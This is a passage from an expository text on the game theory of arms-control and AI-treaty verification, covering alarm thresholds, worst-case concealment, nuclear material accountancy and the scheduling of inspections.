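### Fewest false alarms or greatest deterrence

To illustrate the choice of threshold, Weissenberger uses a simpler curve:

p_D² + (1 − p_F)² = 1.

On the graph of the deterrence region, this is a quarter circle that rises steeply from the bottom left corner and flattens towards the top right. Its shape is realistic, though it does not describe a particular instrument. As the inspector lowers the threshold from a very high value, each additional false alarm at first brings a large gain in detection, and later only a small one.

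With the running payoffs, the inspectee complies if p_D > 0.4 + 0.8p_F. The edge of the deterrence region meets the curve where

41p_D² − 60p_D + 20 = 0,

which has the solutions p_D = 0.514 and p_D = 0.950. The corresponding false-alarm probabilities are 14 and 69 percent. Every threshold between these two deters a violation.

If the inspector is sure of the payoffs, it should choose the minimum-alarm point, with 51 percent detection and 14 percent false alarms, or a point just inside the region next to it. The inspectee complies there, so more detection would gain the inspector nothing, while more false alarms would hurt both sides.

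The inspector could instead make compliance as attractive as possible relative to violation. The difference between the two expected payoffs is 10p_D − 4 − 8p_F. As the inspector lowers its threshold, this difference grows as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings more than 0.8 points of detection. It peaks at 0.81, when the detection probability is 78 percent and the false-alarm probability is 37.5 percent. At this maximum-deterrence point, a compliant inspectee faces more than two and a half times as many false alarms as at the minimum-alarm point.

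False alarms may keep a state out of the treaty. If its payoff outside the treaty is 3, it only breaks even by joining when the false-alarm probability is 37.5 percent. At the minimum-alarm point, it expects a payoff of nearly 4.9 from complying.

A common statistical rule gives a third answer, which is to maximise p_D − p_F. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, a study of voting rules in coalitions, 

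published in 2026, treats the threshold that this rule selects as the one with the best overall detection quality. On the quarter circle it gives 71 percent detection and 29 percent false alarms. The rule maximises deterrence only if an alarm costs a violator as much as it costs a complier, so that V − D equals C − F. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, assume such equal costs, and in their model the incentive to comply is indeed proportional to p_D − p_F. In the running example an alarm costs a violator 10 and a complier 8, which makes a somewhat lower threshold the better deterrent.

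The minimum-alarm point no longer deters a violation if the inspectee values an undetected violation more than the inspector thought. If V is 14, deterrence at a false-alarm probability of 14 percent requires 65 percent detection, but the system provides 51 percent. The maximum-deterrence point also falls slightly short, providing 78.1 percent detection when 78.6 percent is needed. To deter this inspectee, the inspector has to choose a point with between 80 and 92 percent detection and accept a false-alarm probability of more than 40 percent. If V is 15 or more, no threshold on this curve deters a violation, and the inspector needs better instruments or a harsher response.

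### The drop at the edge of the deterrence region

How much such a mistake harms the inspector depends on the inspector's payoffs. Weissenberger gives accepted compliance a value of 1 and a missed violation a value of 0. In one illustration, a false accusation is worth 0.7 and a detected violation 0.3. The inspector therefore prefers any compliance, even with a false accusation, to any violation, even a detected one.

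The inspector's expected payoff is 1 − 0.3p_F if the inspectee complies and 0.3p_D if the inspectee violates. At the minimum-alarm point, these payoffs are 0.96 and 0.15. Raising the threshold slightly beyond that point barely changes p_D or p_F, but it makes violation the better choice for the inspectee, so the inspector's payoff drops from 0.96 to 0.15. Setting the threshold slightly too low causes only a few more false alarms.

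This asymmetry is a reason to leave a safety margin, and Weissenberger considers some caution natural. The table shows the loss from different margins on the quarter circle.

| Operating point | p_D | p_F | Deters if V is below | Inspector's payoff if inspectee complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-alarm | 51% | 14% | 10 | 0.96 |
| Small margin | 60% | 20% | 11 | 0.94 |
| Larger margin | 70% | 29% | 12.4 | 0.91 |
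| Maximum-deterrence | 78% | 37.5% | 13.7 | 0.89 |

The small margin lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.02 and protects it against a 10 percent error in V. The inspector also has little reason to set the threshold at the maximum-deterrence point, because near that point deterrence changes slowly with the threshold while false alarms change quickly. Stopping at 70 percent detection gives up about an eighth of the maximum deterrence and avoids almost a quarter of the false alarms.

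The right margin depends on how uncertain V is. Suppose again that V is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 14. At the minimum-alarm point, the inspectee then has only a 50 percent chance of complying, and the inspector's expected payoff is 0.56. The inspector does best with 80 percent detection and 40 percent false alarms, which deters every inspectee in that range and gives the inspector an expected payoff of 0.88. With this much uncertainty, even the maximum-deterrence point is too lenient, because it maximises deterrence for V = 10 rather than for the higher values at which deterrence could fail.

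Deterring everyone is not always worthwhile. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers a firm that audits people who differ in how much they lose if caught. If audits cost anything, the best uniform audit rate does not deter the people with the least to lose. A treaty inspector must also weigh the harm of false accusations, but it faces a similar choice if deterring violations at the last few possible values of V requires a much lower threshold.

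Weissenberger also considers going beyond the maximum-deterrence point, towards 95 percent detection and 69 percent false alarms. A pessimistic inspector might do this to catch more violations if deterrence failed. One objection is that the inspectee complies at this point, so the inspector would be preparing for a violation that its own model rules out. Weissenberger answers that the inspectee is almost indifferent near either edge of the region, so nobody can confidently predict what it will do. Even so, with the payoffs above, the stricter edge is better than the minimum-alarm point only if the inspector puts the chance of a violation above 56 percent, and an inspector with so little trust would have good reason to doubt the treaty itself.

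### When the inspector is unsure of its partner

So far we have assumed that the inspectee is deterrable, but the inspector may not know which of Weissenberger's three types it faces. Let r be the probability that the inspectee is deterrable and q the probability that it is certain to violate, so the probability that it is certain to comply is 1 − r − q. Let a be the inspector's payoff from a false accusation and b its payoff from a detected violation.

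At a threshold that deters, only the certain violator cheats, and the inspector expects

(1 − q)[1 − (1 − a)p_F] + q b p_D.

If the inspector does not verify, it never accuses anyone. The deterrable state then cheats as well, and the inspector expects 1 − r − q, the chance that the inspectee complies anyway. Comparing the two, verification is better when

r + q b p_D > (1 − q)(1 − a)p_F.

The left side is the benefit of verification, which comes from deterring violations and catching states that are certain to violate. The right side is the harm from accusing states that comply.

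If there are no certain violators, the condition becomes r > (1 − a)p_F. With a = 0.7 and a false-alarm probability of 14.2 percent at the minimum-alarm point, verification is worthwhile if the chance of a deterrable partner exceeds 0.3 × 0.142, or about 4.3 percent. At the maximum-deterrence point, the chance must exceed 11.3 percent, because a more trusting inspector benefits less from a large margin.

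Below these levels, the inspector can do slightly better than switching the system off. It can give up on deterrence and set a high threshold that catches only the most blatant violations. Weissenberger calls this the Bayes solution, after the rule for combining prior probabilities with evidence. Since the deterrable state now cheats, the chance of a violation is w = r + q. The inspector should lower its threshold until the value of the extra detection no longer exceeds the cost of the extra false alarms, which happens where the slope of the detection curve equals

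(1 − w)(1 − a) / (w b).

On the quarter circle the slope is (1 − p_F)/p_D. With r = 4 percent, q = 0, a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, an inspector using the best threshold of this kind detects about 4 percent of violations and accuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 compliers. The inspector's expected payoff is 0.9602 at this threshold, 0.9600 without verification and 0.9574 at the minimum-alarm point. As r rises past 4.3 percent, the minimum-alarm point becomes the best of the three, and the best threshold drops abruptly from a level where alarms are very rare to one where the inspector detects half of all violations.

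According to Weissenberger, not verifying is strictly best only if detecting a violation gains the inspector nothing (b = 0), for instance because the inspector cannot limit the damage. This result ignores the cost of running the verification system. In the example, the Bayes threshold is worth at most 0.0003 more than no verification, so almost any running cost would justify switching the system off.

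Certain violators strengthen the case for the minimum-alarm point, because a system that deters some states also catches others. The minimum-alarm point beats the best Bayes threshold once r exceeds about 2.6 percent if q is 10 percent, or about 1.2 percent if q is 20 percent. If q is above 37 percent, the inspector should lower its threshold beyond the minimum-alarm point even if it is sure of V, because catching certain violators is worth the extra false alarms.

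An inspector that rules out states that are certain to comply could also accuse every time, which Weissenberger equates with having no treaty. The inspector would then get 0.3, the value of a detected violation, because a deterrable state has no reason to comply if it will be accused anyway. The minimum-alarm point is better than this only if the chance that the partner is deterrable exceeds 18 percent. At the stricter edge, with 95 percent detection, a 3 percent chance is enough. A suspicious inspector can therefore justify a treaty more easily if it also insists on a low alarm threshold.

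Weissenberger wrote in 1991, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving and some American specialists argued that arms control needed less verification. The model supports this argument if the other state is likely enough to be one that is certain to comply. In the example, that probability has to be about 96 percent, and few governments would have trusted a recent adversary that much.

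### Thresholds based on prior beliefs

Bradford and Sokkappa's program also recommends a threshold. The user enters the probability that the Soviet Union will comply and a value for each of the four outcomes, and the program finds the threshold with the highest expected value. This standard statistical method treats the probability of compliance as fixed, but under a treaty that probability depends on the threshold.

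Suppose an inspector believes that there is a 10 percent chance of a violation and values the outcomes as above. On the quarter circle, the method gives a threshold with 11 percent detection and 0.6 percent false alarms. Deterrence requires at least 40 percent detection, so a deterrable inspectee will violate with certainty, and the inspector's 10 percent estimate will be wrong because the inspector acted on it.

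Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, find the same conflict in criminal justice. In their model, a court sees noisy evidence about people from two groups with different crime rates. The court classifies people most accurately if it requires less evidence to convict someone from the group with more crime, but it minimises crime if it applies the same standard to both groups. People cannot control the crime rate of their group, so a rule that takes it into account weakens the link between what they do and whether they are punished. The result holds even if some people never commit crimes and others always do.

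If an inspector only wants to prevent violations, this is an argument against setting a higher threshold for friendly states than for hostile ones. The argument applies only if both states have the same detection curve, as the two groups do in the basic model. Weissenberger's inspector also cares about false accusations, so its beliefs about the inspectee still matter at the extremes.

Accuracy is a particularly bad objective for an inspector. At the minimum-alarm point, a deterrable inspectee complies and the inspector judges it correctly 86 percent of the time. If the inspector always accuses, the inspectee violates and accuracy rises to 100 percent. Penn and Patty prove that a designer who wants only accuracy may choose a rule that discourages compliance, because people are easier to classify when nearly all of them behave alike. They also identify objectives under which the designer would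 not do this. Weissenberger's inspector avoids the problem because it prefers a false accusation to a correctly detected violation.

A related model gives some support for low thresholds. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a game in which a sender may lie about itself and a receiver has a detector that sometimes catches the lie. Detectors that catch liars more reliably than they clear honest senders lead to more honesty than detectors with the opposite bias. By this criterion, the maximum-deterrence point encourages honesty, unlike the minimum-alarm point. But the receiver in this game does not commit to a threshold in advance, as the treaty inspector does, and lying does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. The result therefore gives only weak support for a margin in such a treaty.

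All these rules assume that a higher reading is always more suspicious. Penn and Patty show that this assumption can fail when people can fake compliance with less effort than it takes to comply. The best rule may then have two cut-offs and reward only the scores between them or only those outside them. Under a treaty, an inspector might have to raise an alarm over an unusually low reading.

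## Measuring detection against the best available concealment

The detection curves for nuclear tests assumed that the violator does not try to hide the explosion from seismic sensors. Concealment can make an alarm less likely, so p_D depends on how the violator hides the test.

In plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, for example, sensors track the level and density of the liquid in the tanks. They would readily reveal a sudden removal from an idle tank, but they do not measure the plutonium itself. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, point out that a thief could replace the stolen solution with another liquid of the right density without triggering an alarm. The p_D in the deterrence condition must therefore be the one for the hiding method that a violator would actually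 choose.

### Fixing the false-alarm probability first

Avenhaus and colleagues solve this problem for two practical cases, verifying reported data and accounting for nuclear material. In *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) analyze the second case by splitting it into two games.

In the first game, the inspector sets a ceiling on p_F and considers only what happens once the inspectee has decided to violate. The inspector picks a test that keeps p_F within the ceiling, the violator picks a method of concealment, and the two choices determine p_D. The inspector wants a high p_D and the violator wants a low one, so this game is zero-sum even though the treaty game as a whole is not. False alarms, which hurt both sides, occur only under compliance, and the ceiling already limits them. The violator's exact payoffs don't matter as long as it prefers to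 escape detection.

The solution is a detection probability that the inspector can guarantee whatever the violator does, and that the violator can stop the inspector from exceeding. Repeating the calculation for every ceiling on p_F gives a worst-case detection curve. The second game includes the payoffs again, and the inspector chooses an operating point on that curve. Avenhaus and Zamir find that the equilibrium lies where the curve meets the edge of the deterrence region, which corresponds to the minimum-alarm point in Weissenberger's model.

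The method assumes that a compliant inspectee does not tamper with the data. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) drops this assumption and requires false alarms to stay within the limit even under the worst tampering that could occur without a violation. A treaty inspector might need the same precaution if a compliant state scrambled its records to protect commercial secrets.

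To solve the first game, the inspector needs the best test against any given hiding method. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, provides it. For each possible set of data, the inspector divides the likelihood of those data under the violation by their likelihood under compliance. The test raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a fixed level, and by the lemma, no other test with the same p_F detects more violations.

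The violator can do the same calculation, so it looks for the concealment method that is hardest to detect even with the best test for that method. The inspector then has to check that this test does at least as well against every other method. If it does, neither side can improve. Otherwise, the violator will switch methods, and the inspector may have to choose its test at random.

### Choosing between tests at random

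Burr and colleagues compared two alarm rules in simulations of a plant with 13 vessels. The rule that used the largest anomaly in any data stream was better at detecting a loss from a single point, while the rule that used the average anomaly across all streams was better at detecting a loss spread over all the vessels.

Suppose an inspector has two tests with complementary strengths like these, each with a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, and can run only one at a time. The violator has two ways to hide. The figures are illustrative.

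| Inspector's plan | p_D against method 1 | p_D against method 2 | Guaranteed p_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always test A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Always test B | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the inspector always uses one test, the violator picks the concealment method that test detects less often. Test B is the better single choice, but it guarantees only a 40 percent probability of detection. With the payoffs from the running example (V = 10, C = 6, D = 0, F = −2), deterrence at this false-alarm probability requires 48 percent.

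If the inspector uses test A with probability x, the detection probabilities are

method 1: 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x

method 2: 0.3x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.5x.

The first probability rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at 60 percent when x = 0.4. If the violator uses each method half the time, the inspector can't do better than 60 percent, because test A then detects the average of 90 and 30 percent of violations, and test B the average of 40 and 80 percent. The exact frequency isn't critical for deterrence, since any x between 0.16 and 0.64 keeps both detection probabilities above 48 percent.

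The inspector can publish the frequency but must keep each choice of test secret until the violator has committed to a method. A violator that learned the choice in time would use method 2 against test A and method 1 against test B. Average detection would fall to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is worse than always using test B.

An inspector with the resources to run both tests should usually do so. If the tests' errors are independent and either test can trigger an alarm, the inspector detects method 1 with probability 94 percent and method 2 with probability 86 percent. The false-alarm probability rises to 19 percent, but deterrence then requires only 55 percent detection, so the inspector can raise both alarm thresholds and still deter violations.

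All these figures depend on the list of hiding methods. Suppose the violator finds a third method, which test A detects 20 percent of the time and test B 10 percent. No random mixture of the two tests can now guarantee more than a 20 percent chance of detection. A calculated p_D is therefore an upper limit until people with the violator's skills and resources have tried to find a better hiding method.

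### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear material accounting is the classic application of this approach. Inspectors subtract the amount of material they measure from the amount a plant should have according to its records, and call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. If a plant starts a period with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 kilograms at the end. If the inspectors measure 107, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

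For a single period, suppose that the measurement error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the violator takes an amount M,

p_D = Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, as before, and z is the alarm threshold in standard deviations. A false-alarm probability of 5 percent corresponds to z = 1.645.

The violator can also choose how to divide the theft over several periods. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that it needs a fixed total, such as enough plutonium for a bomb, and chooses the division at the start. The inspector sees the MUF for every period and decides at the end whether to raise an alarm. The measurement errors are normally distributed with known spread, and early detection has no special value. Under these assumptions, the best test uses only the sum of the MUF figures. The formula for p_D stays the same, except that σ is now the standard deviation of the sum.

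The proof follows the two steps described above. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test against a known division gives more weight to periods in which the violator takes a lot or the measurements are precise. The violator therefore wants a division that gives the inspector no reason to weight one period more than another. If errors in different periods are independent, it should take amounts proportional to their variances, the squares of their standard deviations. With standard deviations of 3 and 6 kilograms, it takes a fifth of the total in the first period and four-fifths in the second. The best weights against this division are equal, so the best test is the plain sum. Since the sum depends only on the total taken, the violator cannot lower p_D by dividing the theft differently.

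Errors in neighbouring periods are usually linked, because the stock measured at the end of one period is also the starting stock of the next. An overestimate of that stock lowers the first MUF and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum. The general rule accounts for these links, and the plain sum remains the best test as long as inspectors measure stocks and flows independently.

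The table compares a test of the sum with separate tests for each period. The violator wants 8 kilograms of plutonium within a year, the amount the IAEA treats as significant. The error in the annual total has a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, and the errors in different periods are independent and have equal standard deviations. Under each plan, a compliant plant has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm during the year.

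| Periods per year | Separate tests, theft in one period | Separate tests, theft spread evenly | Test on the annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 48% |
| 4 | 84% | 27% | 48% |
| 12 | over 99% | 17% | 48% |

With the running payoffs, deterrence at this false-alarm probability requires a detection probability of 44 percent. The test on the total exceeds that no matter how the violator divides the theft. Monthly tests are almost certain to catch a sudden theft, but a thief who takes material gradually would escape them five times out of six. Burr and colleagues likewise report that less frequent balances are better at detecting slow losses. A thief can also spread the theft across locations by taking a little from each of many tanks. Comparing each tank with the next is then less likely to detect the theft than comparing the totals.

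A test on the annual total cannot raise an alarm before the end of the year, so a thief who took everything in January would have eleven months to use it. To study the effect of this delay, Avenhaus and Zamir let the inspector raise an alarm after the first of two periods. If delay does no harm, the inspector never uses this option.

Avenhaus and Zamir then add a penalty to the inspector for late detection, which grows with the amount taken in the first period, and let the violator abandon its plan halfway. These equations are too complex to solve exactly, so they compute solutions by assuming that the violator considers only one non-zero amount for the first period. In one series of results, as the penalty rises from 5 to 60 percent of the harm from an undetected theft, the inspector's threshold for an early alarm falls by about half, and the violator takes about a third of the material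 in the first period instead of half. Detection hardly changes, at 39 and 40 percent, while false alarms rise from 8 to 11 percent. They consider the effect on performance insignificant, although a compliant plant would face a third more false alarms.

Burr and colleagues prefer a compromise. One test they favour, Page's test, keeps a running sum of the anomalies, subtracts a small allowance each period and never lets the sum fall below zero. Low readings from earlier months therefore don't mask a theft that starts late in the year. They stress that no test is best against every pattern of theft, and they accept tuning the tests to a list of important patterns as long as every other pattern has some chance of causing an alarm. That condition is too weak for deterrence, because a violator that knows or guesses the list will choose a pattern not on it. The inspector therefore needs a 44 percent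 chance of detecting those patterns too.

The best test may also be too weak for a large plant. Burr and colleagues consider one that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with an error of 0.3 percent, or 24 kilograms. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability, a theft would have to be about 79 kilograms for the test to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The formula gives a detection probability of only 9 percent for a theft of 8 kilograms, and the probability reaches the 44 percent needed for deterrence only at about 36 kilograms. Such plants need safeguards besides accountancy, and each of those has its own possibilities for concealment.

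### When hiding is costly

The games above assume that concealment has no drawbacks for the violator, but it often does, as when a state disperses secret weapons production. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) allows for a penalty that grows as the attacker distorts its signal, and treats distortion without a penalty as a special case. With the payoffs in the running example, each unit of concealment penalty has the same deterrent effect as raising the chance of detection by 10 percentage points. Test A alone detects method 2 only 30 percent of the time. Without a concealment penalty, method 2 gives the violator 7, compared with 5.2 for compliance. If the penalty for using method 2 is more than 1.8, test A alone deters both methods.

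Costs also change the best mixture of tests. Suppose method 2 costs the violator 2 and method 1 is still free. The inspector should now use test A 60 percent of the time instead of 40. This mixture detects method 1 with probability 70 percent and method 2 with probability 50 percent, and either method gives the violator an expected payoff of 3. Under the old mixture, the violator could have expected 4 by using method 1. The new mixture therefore deters more strongly, even though the guaranteed detection probability falls from 60 to 50 percent.

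An inspector that only maximised the lowest p_D would miss this improvement, because the game is no longer zero-sum once the violator cares about something besides detection. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) models such games by giving the two sides separate payoffs while keeping the limit on false alarms.

Concealment may be expensive or slow. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that dispersing an AI training run over small sites with 100-megabit internet connections makes it about three times as expensive. Delay reduces the prize if a weapon or an AI model is worth less when it arrives late. If a slow method lowers V from 10 to 7, a 30 percent chance of detection leaves the violator with an expected payoff of 4.9, less than it would get from compliance.

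A slower violation also gives the inspector more chances to notice it. Suppose a violation takes four months and has an independent 20 percent chance of detection each month, for a total chance of 59 percent. If hiding halves the monthly chance but doubles the duration, the total is still 57 percent. If it triples the duration, the total rises to 72 percent, and the violator would have done better not to hide. In the accountancy example, by contrast, the thief gains a great deal by spreading the theft over twelve months, which lowers the chance of detection in each month from over 99 percent to 1.5 percent.

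### Alternative routes

A violator may also avoid an instrument by breaking the treaty in a place or manner it does not cover. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks: checking that the declared uses of AI chips are genuine, that those uses comply with the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. A violator has to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues argue that a regime's overall detection probability is approximately that of its weakest part.

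Suppose that the four checks detect violations with probabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 30 percent, and that each has an independent 3 percent chance of a false alarm. A violator chooses the route covered by the fourth check. Its probability of triggering an alarm is then only 36 percent, including false alarms from the other three checks. A compliant state has an 11 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm across all four. Deterrence therefore requires that a violator face an alarm probability of 49 percent, so the regime fails to deter the violation.

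Raising the best check from 90 to 99 percent does not improve deterrence, because a violator can still use the weakest route. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality to that route raises the chance of an alarm there to 55 percent. The extra false alarms raise the chance needed for deterrence to 51 percent, but the regime now exceeds it. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of redundancy, with up to six separate layers of verification that each cover all four tasks.

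The weakest-part argument has three conditions. The first is that the violator is rational and takes the route with the lowest chance of detection. A violator that misjudges the inspector's abilities may choose a better-guarded route, and then the argument understates the chance of detection.

They also assume that no route costs so much that the violator would accept a greater risk of detection on another. A secret data centre, for example, may cost far more than misuse of a known one. In the running example, with a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, a detection probability of 18 percent is enough to deter use of a route that costs the violator 3, compared with 48 percent for a free route. The weakest route is then the one with the highest expected payoff for the violator, even if another has a lower p_D. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put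 more effort into the areas in which violations are most profitable, and violations also concentrate there.

Finally, the argument does not cover small violations on several routes that add up to a large one. A developer might combine unreported computing in known data centres with some in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues note that this can make detection either less or more likely. Suppose that inspectors check two routes independently and have a 60 percent chance of detecting a full-sized violation on either. Splitting the violation evenly between the routes lowers the total chance of detection to 36 percent if each half has a 20 percent chance of being detected, but raises it to 64 percent if each half has a 40 percent chance.

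Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as having each check look for violations half as large as those the treaty is meant to prevent. Two violations that are each too small for the checks to find then cannot add up to a prohibited one. With four routes, each check would have to find violations a quarter as large as a prohibited one, which are harder to distinguish from measurement error. The inspector could instead add up the unexplained computing on all routes, as nuclear inspectors add up missing material, but it would need an estimate for hidden data centres as well as known ones.

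## Spreading limited inspections over time and sites

If an inspector visits a site in five months out of twelve, a violation that leaves traces for only one month may fall in a month without a visit, however good the instruments are. The detection probability therefore depends on how the inspector spreads its visits and on what the inspectee can learn from past visits.

### A violator that counts visits

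In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections for a larger number of periods, and the inspectee violates in at most one period. An inspection detects the violation if and only if both occur in the same period. The inspectee sees each inspection, so it knows how many are left. The game is zero-sum, and the inspector's payoff is 1 for a detected violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 for compliance throughout.

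Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses it in period 1, an inspectee that has waited can violate safely in period 2. If the inspector saves it, the inspectee knows that an inspection is coming in period 2 and complies. The inspector's payoffs are:

| | Inspectee violates in period 1 | Inspectee waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | −1 | 0 |

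Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in period 1. Its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the inspectee violates at once, and −p if the inspectee waits. The inspector maximizes the lower of these two payoffs by making them equal, which gives p = 1/3. Its expected payoff is then −1/3, so the inspectee gains on average a third of what it would gain from a violation without any inspection. The inspectee's best plan is to violate in period 1 with probability 1/3, and in period 2 only if the inspector has already used its inspection. When both sides play optimally, the inspectee violates with probability 5/9, and the inspector catches one in five of these violations.

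This result also solves the game with three periods and one inspection. If the inspector inspects in period 1 and the inspectee waits, two periods without inspections remain, which are worth −1 to the inspector. If the inspector does not inspect and the inspectee waits, they play the two-period game, which is worth −1/3 to the inspector. When the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability p, the inspector's expected payoff is again 2p − 1 if the inspectee violates immediately, and −p − (1 − p)/3 if the inspectee waits. These are equal at p = 1/4, and the value of the game is −1/2.

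The inspector inspects in the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets the highest probability because the inspectee can violate the treaty freely after an earlier inspection but has no time left to do so after an inspection in the last period.

Part of the inspectee's advantage is that it can call off the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger compare Dresher's game with one by Thomas and Nisgav, in which a smuggler must cross a strait before the cargo spoils. With two nights and one patrol, a smuggler who doesn't cross on the first night must cross on the second, even if the patrol is certain to be there. The patrol goes out on each night with probability 1/2, and the game's value to the patrol is 0, compared with −1/3 in Dresher's game.

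### The general solution

von Stengel solves the game for n periods, m inspections and any size of penalty. Let R be the penalty ratio, which is the inspectee's loss from a detected violation divided by its gain from an undetected one. In terms of the four payoffs, R = (C − D)/(V − C), and Dresher assumed R = 1. Define

s(n, m) = Σ (n choose i) R^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m,

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i periods out of n. If an undetected violation costs the inspector 1, the value of the game to the inspector is

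−(n − 1 choose m) / s(n, m),

and it should inspect in the first period with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

With three periods, one inspection and R = 1, s(3, 1) is 4 and s(2, 0) is 1, so the value is −2/4 and the probability is 1/4, as found above. After each period, the inspector applies the formula again to the remaining periods and inspections.

Foster's estimates from the test-ban talks assumed 25 unidentified seismic events a year. With R = 1 and inspections that never miss a violation, the value to the inspector is −0.48 with seven inspections and −0.77 with three. If the Soviet Union could not have counted the visits, the values would have been −0.44 and −0.76. Counting would therefore have helped a violator only slightly, because at these penalties neither number of inspections was enough to deter it.

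The formula assumes the inspector knows whether a violation occurred in a period without an inspection. A real inspector would seldom know this, but the assumption makes no difference in Dresher's game. If the single violation has already succeeded, later inspections cannot change the result, so the inspector can always act as if the violation is still to come.

von Stengel proved that the same plan works when the inspectee intends several violations, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material. The probability of inspection depends on the number of periods and inspections left, but not on the number of violations. Suppose that the inspectee in the three-period game wants to violate twice, with equal rewards. The inspector still inspects in period 1 with probability 1/4. The inspectee violates in period 1 with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4, and the value to the inspector falls from −1/2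 to −3/4.

Von Stengel shows that this result holds if and only if the ratio of penalty to reward is the same for every violation, but offers no intuitive reason for it beyond the algebra. The condition is a poor fit for a state that steals material for a bomb. Most of the reward comes with the theft that completes the bomb, so the penalties for earlier thefts would have to be small, but a real state would probably lose a great deal if inspectors caught the first one. The inspector's best plan would then depend on how far it thought the programme had advanced.

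### Hidden visits and fixed quotas

If the inspectee cannot see the inspections, for example because they are made by a remote sensor, it must choose when to violate without knowing how many are left. The inspector can then make every period equally risky. In the running example (V = 10, C = 6, D = 0, F = −2), error-free inspections deter violations if they cover more than 40 percent of the periods. One hidden inspection in two periods covers 50 percent, so the inspectee complies. If the inspection is visible, the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability 2/7 (R = 1.5), and the inspectee expects 7.1 from its best plan, more than the 6 it gets from compliance.

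The table shows what the inspectee can expect over twelve months.

| Inspections per year | Inspectee's payoff if visits are hidden | Inspectee's payoff if it can count visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 6 (complies) | 6.8 |
| 7 | 6 (complies) | 6.2 |

If the inspectee can count visits, it can wait until the inspector has used them all and then violate the treaty, so no fixed number of visits below twelve removes the temptation completely. Even inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to an announced plan, only delays the violation until the visits run out.

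As one remedy, the treaty could set a frequency of inspections instead of a number and use a public randomising device, which von Stengel mentions as a possible extension. Suppose the device orders a visit each month with a probability of 41 percent, whatever happened before. The inspectee then cannot use past visits to predict the next one, and it complies in every month. The inspector makes 4.9 visits a year on average, but in about one year in seven it makes at most two or at least eight. A host that regards each visit as spying may refuse such an open-ended commitment. The quotas that Washington and Moscow discussed protected the host from this, but a quota also lets the host know when no visits are left.

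### Detecting a violation in time

Finding a violation may be useless if it comes too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this with a critical time, which acts as the response window for a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the model as a sequence of such windows. An inspection at the end of a window can find a violation that began at its start, and any later inspection is too late. If the inspectee cannot react to the visits and there are no false alarms, the inspector deters a violation when

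m/n > (V − C) / (p_D(V − D)),

where n is now the number of windows and p_D is the detection probability of a single inspection. In the running example, an inspector that finds 80 percent of violations has to inspect half of the windows. One that finds 43 percent has to inspect 93 percent of them, and one that finds less than 40 percent cannot deter a violation even by inspecting every window.

Shorter windows require more inspections. If inspections are perfect, the inspector needs five a year for a window of one month and eleven for a window of two weeks. This matters for any agreement under which the window shrinks over time, such as a pause in AI development.

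Avenhaus and Krieger apply the formula to a night watchman at a museum. The shift lasts twelve hours and a burglary takes fifteen minutes, so there are 48 windows. If a burglar would lose three times as much from getting caught as from success he would gain, the watchman has to inspect a quarter of the windows, or one an hour on average. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that managers set such schedules by common sense, but the formula shows what a schedule implies about the burglar.

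Other models have no sharp deadline, and the harm from a violation grows steadily until the inspector finds it. Rothenstein and Zamir make this assumption for a single inspection, and *Playing for time* (2005) makes it for a sequence of inspections with both kinds of error. Suppose that an inspection at the end of each year always finds a violation, and that the inspector can make one extra visit during the year. If the inspectee can see the visit, it can start a violation either in January or just after the visit. The inspector should come at mid-year, which limits the delay to six months in both cases. The date can be fixed because the year-end inspection still catches a violation that starts after the visit. If the inspector can make several extra visits that the inspectee can see, it should space them evenly, so three extra visits reduce the delay to three months.

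For a hidden visit on a random date, Avenhaus and Krieger give the average detection delay as one year divided by e (about 2.72), or 4.4 months. The inspector picks a date in the first 7.6 months, because a later visit would save too little time. To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed what the violator gains during the average delay, which is six months if the visit is visible and 4.4 months if it is hidden. If the extra visit misses one violation in five, these delays rise to 6.7 and 5.4 months.

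### Missed violations and false alarms

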